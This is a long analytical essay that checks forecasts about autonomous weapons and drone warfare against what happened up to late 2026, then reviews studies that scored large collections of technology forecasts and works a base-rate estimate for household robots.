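In July 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed the best-known forecast, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*. It defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as a small, armed four-rotor drone that searches for people meeting set criteria and kills them. The definition excluded drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. The signatories thought autonomous weapons were feasible within "years, not decades". They expected the weapons, which need no rare materials, to become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles and then to reach terrorists and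 warlords through the black market.

Other people gave very different dates. Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped launch the letter, recalls that campaigners for a ban said autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away. His colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", and Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some autonomy was probably achievable already. In 2017 the Russian ambassador to the UN weapons talks told him angrily that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. That year a Turkish manufacturer unveiled the Kargu, a small attack drone that it says can recognise targets with machine learning.

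Russell took his argument to a wider public with *Slaughterbots*, a short film that premiered at the same UN talks in November 2017. In the film, a company shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills that person. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones on politicians and students. *Drone Swarms*, a US government publication, reports that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

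The film's main idea is that one person can launch as many autonomous drones as he can buy, whereas a thousand remotely piloted drones attacking at once need about a thousand pilots. Russell therefore called autonomous drones potential weapons of mass destruction. Walsh, Russell and Tegmark similarly warned in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* of cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands anonymously.

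The 2018 report on malicious use of AI made more modest predictions. Terrorists would adapt commercial drones and driverless vehicles, and one person would be able to attack with many machines. In its fictional example, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb recognises a finance minister and explodes, killing her.

### The critics

Some critics objected to the proposed ban more than to the forecast. Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the letter's proposal "unrealistic and dangerous" (Tegmark, 2015, *Wallace defends AI weapons*). CNAS (2015) pointed out that governments had no shared definition of autonomous weapons. At a UN meeting that year, some said such weapons already existed, while Britain said they "do not and may never" exist.

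Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at CNAS, wrote the best-known reply to the film. He accepted that the technology existed but called the film "very much science fiction" (extract in CNAS, 2017). Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he disputed: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

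Scharre took military robots seriously. In 2014 he predicted that armed forces would fight as swarms, with more mass, coordination and speed, according to The Nation (2024). In 2018 he gave a talk about a drone that would find and attack an enemy without asking permission, and the organisers wrote in their summary that the technology was not ready yet but would be very soon (Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*). He and Russell mostly disagreed about what people would do with the technology.

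Three years after the film, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* made a different objection. He wrote that nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were harder to make or less useful than the campaigners claimed.

### Three degrees of autonomy

With remote control, a person uses the drone's camera feed to steer it all the way to the target. With automatic guidance in the last stretch, a person picks the target and the drone completes the approach, even if it loses its radio link. With autonomous selection, a person launches the weapon and it selects its own target.

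In a 2021 statement reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as those whose sensors respond to a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

Some weapons met this definition long before 2015. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects. A land mine also qualifies on a loose reading. The letter's signatories worried about machines that recognise people from images, which is much harder than detecting radar. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar, but that an image-recognition system might mistake the child for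 a soldier.

Whether each forecast came true depends on which degree of autonomy it meant.

| Forecast | Person steers | Person picks target, machine finishes | Machine picks target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible within years (2015) | Already true | True | True of radars since the 1980s, and probably of people by about 2020 |
| Cheap and mass-produced (2015) | True | Partly true | Not yet |
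| Used by terrorists (2015) | True | No well-documented case | No confirmed case |
| Forces fight as swarms (2014) | Many drones, but each with its own pilot | Small groups only | Not yet |
| Unknown attackers kill thousands (2017) | Has not happened | Has not happened | Has not happened |
| Robots assassinate politicians (2018) | Attempted in 2018 | No known case | No known case |

Only the last column meets the letter's definition. Its signatories were therefore right about feasibility, but the drones that have been mass-produced cheaply and used by terrorists are of a kind they explicitly excluded.

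### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many news outlets reported in 2021 that an autonomous weapon had hunted people for the first time. Their source was a paragraph by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. During an offensive that began in March 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. According to the panel, combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 hunted down and attacked the troops and their supply convoys. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

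The "or" makes it unclear which machines made the attacks, and a drone programmed to work without a link might still have had an operator at the time. The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It wrote of "significant casualties", which The Verge took to mean Haftar's forces, but the sentence seems to refer to their Pantsir air-defence systems. Howitzers and rockets supported the same offensive, so any particular death would be hard to attribute to a drone.

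Kallenborn thought the UN panel's text "heavily implies" that machine learning had selected targets, while Jack McDonald of King's College London said that the Kargu-2 could be used that way but that no outsider knew whether it had been. The drone's manufacturer denied that it had attacked autonomously (Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021)). İsmail Demir, who then ran Turkey's defence procurement, said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order to strike, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both had an interest in denying it, since a UN embargo covered the weapons and the panel had named Turkey as their supplier.

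Russell nevertheless treats the case as settled and cites it as proof that autonomous weapons exist. The case is good evidence that an army had a drone that could attack on its own by 2020, but weak evidence that the army used this ability on people. Better evidence may never appear because, as Kallenborn pointed out, a Kargu-2 attacking on its own looks exactly like one with an operator. Outsiders therefore could not have checked a forecast that "an autonomous weapon will kill a person by 2020".

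### What drones have done in Ukraine

There is far more evidence from Ukraine, although most of it comes from governments at war. Both sides rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing goggles flies into the target. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised a million drones for the following year, and Ukrainian officials later reported about two million. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million in a year, according to a Reuters report cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Outsiders cannot check either total, and both include larger aircraft as well as small quadcopters. But even if the true figures were half as large, drones would have become cheap and common within ten years of the letter. By Horowitz's count, more than ninety militaries and armed groups had drones around the time the letter appeared, but only about a dozen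 had armed ones.

People often quote a figure of about 70% for the share of casualties that drones cause, but several different estimates lie behind it.

| Estimate | What it covers | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 70% | Russian and Ukrainian military casualties, early 2025 | Statement by Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian MP, to the *New York Times* |
| 60–70% | Damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, early 2025 | Field research by the Royal United Services Institute in London |
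| 27% of deaths, 30% of injuries | Civilians in Ukraine, January 2025 | Cases checked by UN human rights monitors, short-range drones only |

The first estimate comes from an official on one side, and no independent body has published a count of soldiers' wounds by weapon. Unlike shells, drones film their own strikes, so counts based on video will tend to overstate the share of damage drones cause. Attribution can be ambiguous even with perfect records. Suppose that of 100 wrecked vehicles, drones alone destroyed 30, other weapons destroyed 30, and mines stopped the remaining 40 before a drone finished them off. Drones then account for 30% or 70%, depending on whether the 40 shared cases are credited to them.

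The UN figures, which are the most reliable, are lower partly because missiles, bombs and shells do much of the harm to civilians away from the front. Monitors verified that short-range drones killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. The real totals are probably higher, because the monitors could not reach every place. Pilots watching live video presumably steered most of these drones, so human control did not prevent attacks on civilians. In 2025 a UN commission found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson amounted to crimes against humanity.

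### Machine guidance by 2026

Jamming has been the main reason for adding autonomy to drones in Ukraine. If an enemy cuts the radio link just before impact, a piloted drone usually misses, but one that can follow a chosen target by itself may still hit it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. No independent trial seems to have confirmed this, and developers have a reason to quote their best results.

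These drones are certainly in use. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, describes semi-autonomous drones with "last-mile" guidance in the Russia-Ukraine war. How common they are is less clear. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, so this order would have equipped fewer than 1% of them, though other companies sell similar kits. Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy by controlling drones through long optical fibres.

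Weapons that pick their own targets are rarer still. In November 2026 campaigners for a ban said that armed drones able to strike independently had been deployed in some cases but not widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. They have little reason to play down the problem, so this is fairly good evidence that autonomous target selection had not become routine. Swarms are at a similar stage. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units were using software to coordinate drones, typically three at a time, which is well short of what Scharre predicted in 2014.

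The three degrees also leave out some uses of AI. Qubit notes that the Israeli army used AI to help compile lists of targets in Gaza. An officer who checks each name carefully before approving it is choosing the target himself. But if he approves hundreds with a glance at each, the AI's output in practice determines the targets, even though the weapon itself has no autonomy.

### Why simple drones came first

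None of this required a generally intelligent robot, because the pilot supplies the intelligence and the machine only has to fly. A drone also avoids handling objects, the hardest problem in robotics, because it touches nothing until it reaches its target. Moravec's paradox helps explain why armies had millions of drones while household robots still struggled with laundry.

Armies also accept failure rates that no household would. The Royal United Services Institute estimated in 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. At about $500 a drone, an army can afford several for each hit, whereas a household robot that dropped most of the plates would be useless at any price. Software for a driverless car must almost never make a mistake, but Russell thought a weapon that worked 80% of the time would be perfectly adequate by military standards. A driverless taxi company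 must also convince regulators and passengers that its cars are safe, while the people a weapon endangers have no say in its approval.

Remote control is also more practical for an army than for a household-robot company, because an army is willing to pay a pilot who can work several kilometres behind the front.

Adoption was fast partly because most of the parts already existed. Makers of phones, toys and camera drones had spent years bringing down the price of batteries, motors and cameras. By Denain and Rivière's figures, the war sped up the growth of small piloted drones only moderately, so it may have changed how people used them more than how many the world could make. Humanoid robots lack a comparable supply of existing parts, especially gearboxes.

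The war added urgent demand, so governments bought huge numbers of drones without waiting for a finished design, and soldiers reported within days what worked. This case does not fit well with Brooks's view that deployment usually comes at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration, although hobbyists had been racing FPV drones for about a decade before Ukraine bought them in bulk. Military money alone does not seem to produce the same speed. The United States, which was not fighting for its survival, planned to field thousands of inexpensive drones, but the plan had fallen short of expectations by late 2025, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*.

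### Armed groups and individuals

The letter's forecast that such weapons would spread to terrorists quickly came true for remotely piloted drones. In October 2016 a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in Iraq, and the group then used many small commercial drones against Iraqi troops in Mosul. In August 2018, six months after the report on malicious use, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. He was unhurt. The attackers had adapted commercial drones, as forecast in the report, but there is no sign that the drones recognised anybody.

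The deadliest cases are more recent. In October 2023 drones attacked a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The government said 89 people died, an opposition monitoring group counted more, and nobody claimed responsibility. In September 2025 a drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher, Sudan, killed more than 70 people. Rescuers and the army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that UN experts and others say gets weapons from abroad. Such groups are closer to armies than to terrorist cells. Another, the Houthis in Yemen, has hit targets hundreds of miles away and got much of its drone technology from Iran.

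Individuals have done far less harm. In 2015 a man protesting against nuclear power landed a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, and no one was hurt. In 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Nashville whom it accused of planning to attack an electricity substation with a drone. He had discussed the plan with undercover agents.

No terrorist attack has come close to the massacres in *Slaughterbots*, so Scharre has been more accurate than the film so far, but some of his four objections have held up better than others. Governments now mass-produce small armed drones, though as battlefield weapons and mostly with human pilots. Defences exist, as he said, but enough drones get through to cause most of the damage in a major war. He was confident that governments could keep military weapons from terrorists, but this mattered less than he thought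 because many groups bought civilian drones.

In October 2023, Hamas showed that an armed group could carry out a large coordinated attack. It used small drones to disable Israeli observation posts and then killed about 1,200 people, mostly with guns. Terrorists who want to kill many people have had simpler methods than building a drone swarm. In Nice in 2016, for example, one man killed 86 people with a lorry. The availability of these simpler methods probably explains the absence of mass drone attacks better than any shortage of technology.

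The film gave no date, so that absence does not refute it. Using the method Kalra and Paddock applied to cars, we can conclude from nine years without such an attack only that the risk was below about 28% a year, at 95% confidence (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The risk may also rise if reliable software for picking targets becomes easy to copy. It is hard to credit the warning with preventing an attack, since governments never adopted the ban Russell wanted.

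### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2021 Russia, the United States and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that the talks continued without a concrete goal.

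At the latest conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years but did not decide whether it will be binding. A group of government experts will make recommendations on this, including whether the instrument should be a protocol to the convention (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

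Supporters can point to earlier successes. The same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them on any scale. When campaigners could not get bans on landmines and cluster munitions by consensus, they negotiated treaties elsewhere, and they could try this again. A month before the Geneva conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Russell also cites the ban on biological weapons. President Nixon gave up these weapons in 1969 after concluding that cheap weapons of mass destruction would make America less secure.

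Russell's comparison works best for the mass-attack drones in his film, because powerful states have little use for a weapon that lets small groups kill thousands. He describes a possible compromise that would ban only small anti-personnel weapons, much like an 1868 agreement against exploding projectiles below 400 grams. The major powers could keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell worries, though, that manufacturers would keep pushing against any size limit and that a black market would develop.

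There are stronger reasons to doubt that a treaty would restrain armies soon. Any member can block a binding text, and the main producers are among those opposed. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban among countries that make no such weapons would be of little use. Even the landmine treaty has weakened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left it by early 2026 because they feared Russia. Nuclear weapons inspectors can look for large plants and rare materials, but a software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one. An army that loses drones to jamming every day has an immediate reason to make that update.

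The ICRC said in 2021 that the limits it proposed were in line with current military practice, which suggested that states would give up little by accepting them. The limits have probably become harder to accept since, because the war in Ukraine has given armies a reason to want machines that recognise soldiers. A non-binding text in 2028 therefore seems more likely than a treaty that the main producers join.

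The treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants would not affect most current drone warfare. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict other autonomous weapons. Most current drone attacks would fall outside it because a pilot chooses the target, either by steering a first-person-view (FPV) drone into a soldier or by marking him on a screen and letting the drone finish the approach. Existing law already forbids pilots from targeting civilians.

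## How large collections of technology forecasts scored

People remember Simon's chess prediction and Musk's million robotaxis because they failed, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often forecasts fail. Some researchers have instead collected large numbers of forecasts and scored them all by the same rule. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) scored predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Technical experts were at best slightly more accurate than other people. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a bad sign for forecasts of harm.

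### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to rate each one after the deadline. The scale ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

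About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, but in every other field fewer than half were. The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts that businesses would use computers widely and that homes would receive satellite broadcasts, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright's explanation is that computers had already been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. The computers in robots have followed such a trend, but nobody has a comparable curve for how skilfully robots use their hands.

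Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the 100 forecasts on their first list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they meant that 90–95% would come true. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 less likely innovations, on which they would accept an even bet, "give or take a factor of five". That means probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the first 100 above 83%.

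If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was

0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is much better. Muehlhauser admits that the book is ambiguous, because Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict the future.

### Forecasts checked against their dates

Between 2011 and 2018, analysts at the Tauri Group, a Virginia consultancy that later became Bryce, carried out three studies of when predicted events happened. They searched old documents for dated forecasts and then looked for evidence of each event. A forecast succeeded if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, if a 1990 forecast predicted an event for 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003, so the forecast failed if the event happened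 in 1995.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covers 310 forecasts and reports that only a forecast's method and how far ahead it looked made a statistically significant difference to its accuracy. Forecasts from numerical data were the most accurate, but experts' forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that numerical methods are best for predicting when.

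Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that study's success rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though the scoring rule allowed them a larger error: six years either way on a 20-year forecast, compared with a year and a half on a five-year one.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others. The second study, which checked 1,055 forecasts from 300 documents, had the same result, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). This is surprising given the record of driverless cars and laundry robots, and the reason isn't clear from the data. "Autonomous or robotic" can cover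 drones, factory arms and other machines with narrow jobs, whose progress is easier to measure than a household robot's. The result is therefore only weak support for any predicted arrival date of a general-purpose humanoid.

For the third study, Muehlhauser commissioned the firm to look only at forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to technology. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents and found that 152 (35%) had succeeded. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37%, and economic forecasts did worst, at 18%. This time, longer forecasts did about as well as shorter ones, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

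| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Extending trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert panels | 61 | 16% |

The methods were applied to different questions, so the higher score for trends may not mean that trends are a better guide than experts. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND panel's 1964 report, while half of the numerical trend forecasts were United Nations figures for urban and rural populations. Population usually changes slowly, so the UN's statisticians had an easier job than a panel that had to put dates on weather control and household robots.

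Mullins also concludes that every method is better than guessing, but the results do not show this for expert panels. A random guess would succeed 21% of the time by Mullins's calculation, and expert panels succeeded 17% of the time after a few extreme errors were removed. The statistical test checked only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing. Expert panels were not, but that does not mean they were better. Trends, models and scenarios did clearly beat 21%.

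Another conclusion, that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, needs care when applied to robots, because analysts can measure a forecast's timing error only if the event has happened. In the sample used for the statistics, 236 of 423 predicted events had happened, so the average timing error leaves out the other 187. The RAND panel's forecast of household robots, for example, would count as a failure but would not affect the average delay.

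### Why the military forecasts scored 76%

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, scored 81 forecasts of military technology made in the 1990s, mostly for 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts in fields they knew, giving each a mark from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76, more than five times the success rate Fye and colleagues found for long-term forecasts.

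Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if, at any time before the deadline, any advanced country had a fully tested system, sold one or used one experimentally. One forecast was that armies would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout, and a single experimental vehicle would have been enough to make it true. The rule therefore measures when a capability first existed. Kott and Perconti chose it because they didn't want to score forecasts of wars, and armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon in quantity.

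Some of the 81 forecasts also contradicted each other. One writer predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have one. Both can't be right, so a perfect score is impossible, but if no such gun appears, the second forecast succeeds.

Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment. This agrees with Albright's result, although many of Albright's items were not military.

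None of these scores includes technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious gap, because failing to foresee a weapon can hurt an army as badly as spending money on one that never arrives. The same problem affects forecasts of how technology will be used for harm.

### Published dates for human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University and Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Singularity Institute in California, analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them made in the 1950s and 1960s. Most of the predicted dates had not yet passed, so they measured how far ahead each prediction was instead of counting successes. More than a third were for 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date 20 years away is soon enough to interest readers, but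 few people will check it when it arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala found little support for a popular theory that people predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to benefit from it themselves. Their other finding, that experts' dates looked no different from other people's, rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. The 62 predictions counted as experts' were those marked "expert authority", a label for how someone had arrived at a date. That group could have included amateurs who relied on an expert, and it left out some experts who gave arguments. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

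The finding about 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column, but it describes only people who published a date. Suppose 1,000 people have an opinion, and 200 of them expect human-level AI within 25 years. If half of those 200 publish a date but only one in 20 of the others does, the record will contain 100 early dates and 40 late ones. A reader would think most people expected AI soon, although 800 of the 1,000 did not.

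A long run of forecasts that human-level AI is 20 years away doesn't prove that the latest one is wrong. If it arrives in 2035, a "20 years" forecast made in 2015 will have been exactly right, even though every such forecast made before 2010 will have been wrong by more than five years.

### Kurzweil and the science-fiction writers

In 2010 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, meaning that they came true a year or two late. Together these make up the 86% that his admirers often cite. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia that an article had cited in support of the 86%, and he put the accuracy at 7%.

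Luu and Kurzweil graded different lists of predictions, so strictness explains only part of the difference in their scores. Armstrong tried a fairer method by asking volunteers to grade predictions from a 1999 book by Kurzweil. They judged roughly half of the predictions for 2009 to be at least partly true, but more than half of those for 2019 to be false. One of the false predictions for 2019 was that reliable household robots would be everywhere.

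Luu mainly criticizes Kurzweil for expecting nearly everything to grow exponentially and rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would add more than a year every year within a decade. By Luu's figures, life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Forecasts based on numerical trends have the best record in the Tauri Group's studies, but they lose that advantage if the forecaster starts from the wrong number or assumes the wrong curve.

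In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored several hundred predictions by three science-fiction writers. Of those it could mark as clearly right or wrong, Arthur C. Clarke got about 47% right, Isaac Asimov 44% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had commissioned the work. He thought Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's poor and Clarke's in between, and concluded that the record of futurists was fine overall. He was responding to the argument that long-range forecasts fail so reliably that nobody should act on them.

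Luu objected that the scoring had been too generous, particularly to Asimov. Even if the scores are right, how impressive 44% is depends on how surprising the predictions were. One of Asimov's best predictions, made in 1964, was that robots would exist by 2014 but would be neither common nor very good. Factories had well over a million robot arms by then, so a strict judge might say robots were common, but for robots in homes his prediction was much closer than the RAND panel's.

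### One forecast, two verdicts

Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) reviews what people can learn from old long-range forecasts. One of its examples of vague wording is the RAND report's prediction that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

A lenient judge might count any machine that does a routine service job without an attendant, and any machine that beats the best people at a classic test of intellect. This judge would mark the forecast correct, because by 2000 banks had cash machines, many homes had dishwashers and Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov. A stricter judge might require a robot that does several household chores and is in a tenth of homes, as well as a machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test it has never seen. Neither existed in 2000, so this judge would mark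 the forecast wrong.

Both readings fit the wording. If 30 forecasts in a collection of 100 are this vague, and 40 of the other 70 are correct, the score can range from 40% to 70%, depending on how the judge reads the vague ones.

A scoring rule can also give odd results for precise forecasts that it does not suit. Muehlhauser found several cases in the study he had commissioned from Mullins. In 1978 a forecaster wrote that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But the rule treated the forecast as a prediction of when the share would first reach about 55%. That happened in 1985, just outside the permitted years, so the forecast counted as a failure. The study also included forecasts that something would not happen, such as that fusion power would still be insignificant in 2000, which have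 no arrival date to check.

### Other reasons to distrust a score

A forecaster can get a high score by choosing easy predictions. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, explaining that Caplan mostly bets against other people's bold claims. The State of AI Report instead tries to predict unusual events. In 2026 it reviewed 69 predictions for the coming year that it had made since 2018 and gave itself 57%, with half marks for partial successes. It points out that predicting "nothing unusual" would have scored well. The report graded its own predictions, as Brooks did, so an outside judge might give a different figure. Most of the studies of older forecasts, however, don't discuss what an easy score would have been.

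Most old forecasts came without probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Kahn and Wiener are unusual because they left enough clues to estimate how likely they thought their forecasts were.

Judges' knowledge of what happened is another source of error. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how something turned out think it was more predictable than it was. Albright's judges gave one of their highest ratings to a forecast of cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". A reader in 1967 could have imagined many things from this wording, but now that the internet and optical fibre exist, it sounds like a description of them.

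Researchers can score only the forecasts they can find and check. Mullins could not settle about 325 of the 761 suitable forecasts, mostly for lack of time or evidence. The success rate among the rest was 35%, but the overall rate would have been 20% if all the unsettled forecasts had failed and 63% if they had all succeeded. Forecasts that nobody wrote down leave an even bigger gap. An engineer who thought in 1964 that household robots were a century away probably had no reason to publish this, and RAND surveyed only the people it invited.

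Muehlhauser concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts. Besides the problems above, he noted that forecasters rarely had much incentive to be accurate, because hardly anyone planned to check. Researchers also cannot easily tell whether a method made a forecast accurate, since forecasters did not choose their methods at random.

He thinks the most useful evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began asking experts for probabilities on precisely worded political and economic questions in the 1980s. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead, and by about 16 points on longer questions, mostly three to five years ahead. Accuracy declined less than people often claim, although few of the questions were about technology and few of the ten-year forecasts had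 come due.

In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes in borders. This is one of the few direct tests of long-range forecasts of a danger, and it suggests that expertise can help with some such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's scoring of its 2022 tournament covered only three years.

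### Using a base rate

Despite these problems, the scores can give a reader a starting estimate. Suppose a robot company announces in December 2026 that by the end of 2031 a million homes will have a robot that washes dishes, folds laundry and tidies up without a remote operator. The reader first has to choose a reference class.

Forecasts of up to five years succeeded about 38% of the time in Fye and colleagues' study. A narrower class is Brooks's list of executives' promises about driverless cars, none of which he counts as fulfilled out of the 18 that were due. Laplace's rule of succession turns 0 out of 18 into 1/20, or 5%. The household robot resembles the cars more closely, because the forecast comes from a seller and concerns wide use of a complicated machine. If the reader gives the cars two-thirds of the weight, the starting estimate is

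(2/3) × 5% + (1/3) × 38% = 16%

The reader then adjusts for evidence about this particular case. A 16% chance means odds of 16 to 84, or 0.19. For each piece of evidence, the reader estimates how many times more likely it would be if the claim were going to come true than if it were not, and multiplies the odds by that number.

Robots learned Holson's chores faster than he expected, and the reader might judge this twice as likely if the claim is true. On the other hand, robots still fail about half the time in trials, and no factory makes humanoids in anything like the necessary numbers. The reader might judge this only a third as likely if a million homes will have such robots in five years. The new odds are

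0.19 × 2 × 1/3 = 0.127

which is a probability of about 11%. The 2 and the 1/3 are personal judgements, and the 2 may be too high, because the car companies also had impressive demonstrations and still missed their dates.

The choice of reference class matters more. With the same adjustments, a reader who started from 38% would end at 29%, and one who started from 5% would end at 3%, so it is worth trying more than one class before trusting the answer. All three readers should still doubt the company's date.

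The reader also needs a range of dates, because a claim that fails in 2031 may come true later. If household robots take 13 years from Physical Intelligence's results to reach the public, as long as driverless cars took, they will do so in late 2038. If reaching a million homes takes roughly three more years, the median date for that is the end of 2041, 15 years away.

For the spread, the reader could borrow the pattern in the RAND panel's answers, where the middle half ran from two-thirds to one and two-thirds of the median wait. Here that means 10 to 25 years:

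| By the end of | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 2031 | 11% |
| 2036 | 25% |
| 2041 | 50% |
| 2051 | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% |

The RAND pattern shows how much experts disagreed, and their actual errors could easily be larger than that disagreement. Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence is a reason to widen the range further, for example by moving the 75% date to 2060.

Some kinds of new evidence should change these numbers much more than others. If an independent test in 2028 found that a robot completed 99% of its chores in homes it had never seen, that would justify moving most of the dates several years earlier. Another video of a robot folding a shirt should hardly change them, because companies could already make such videos when the reader wrote the first estimate.
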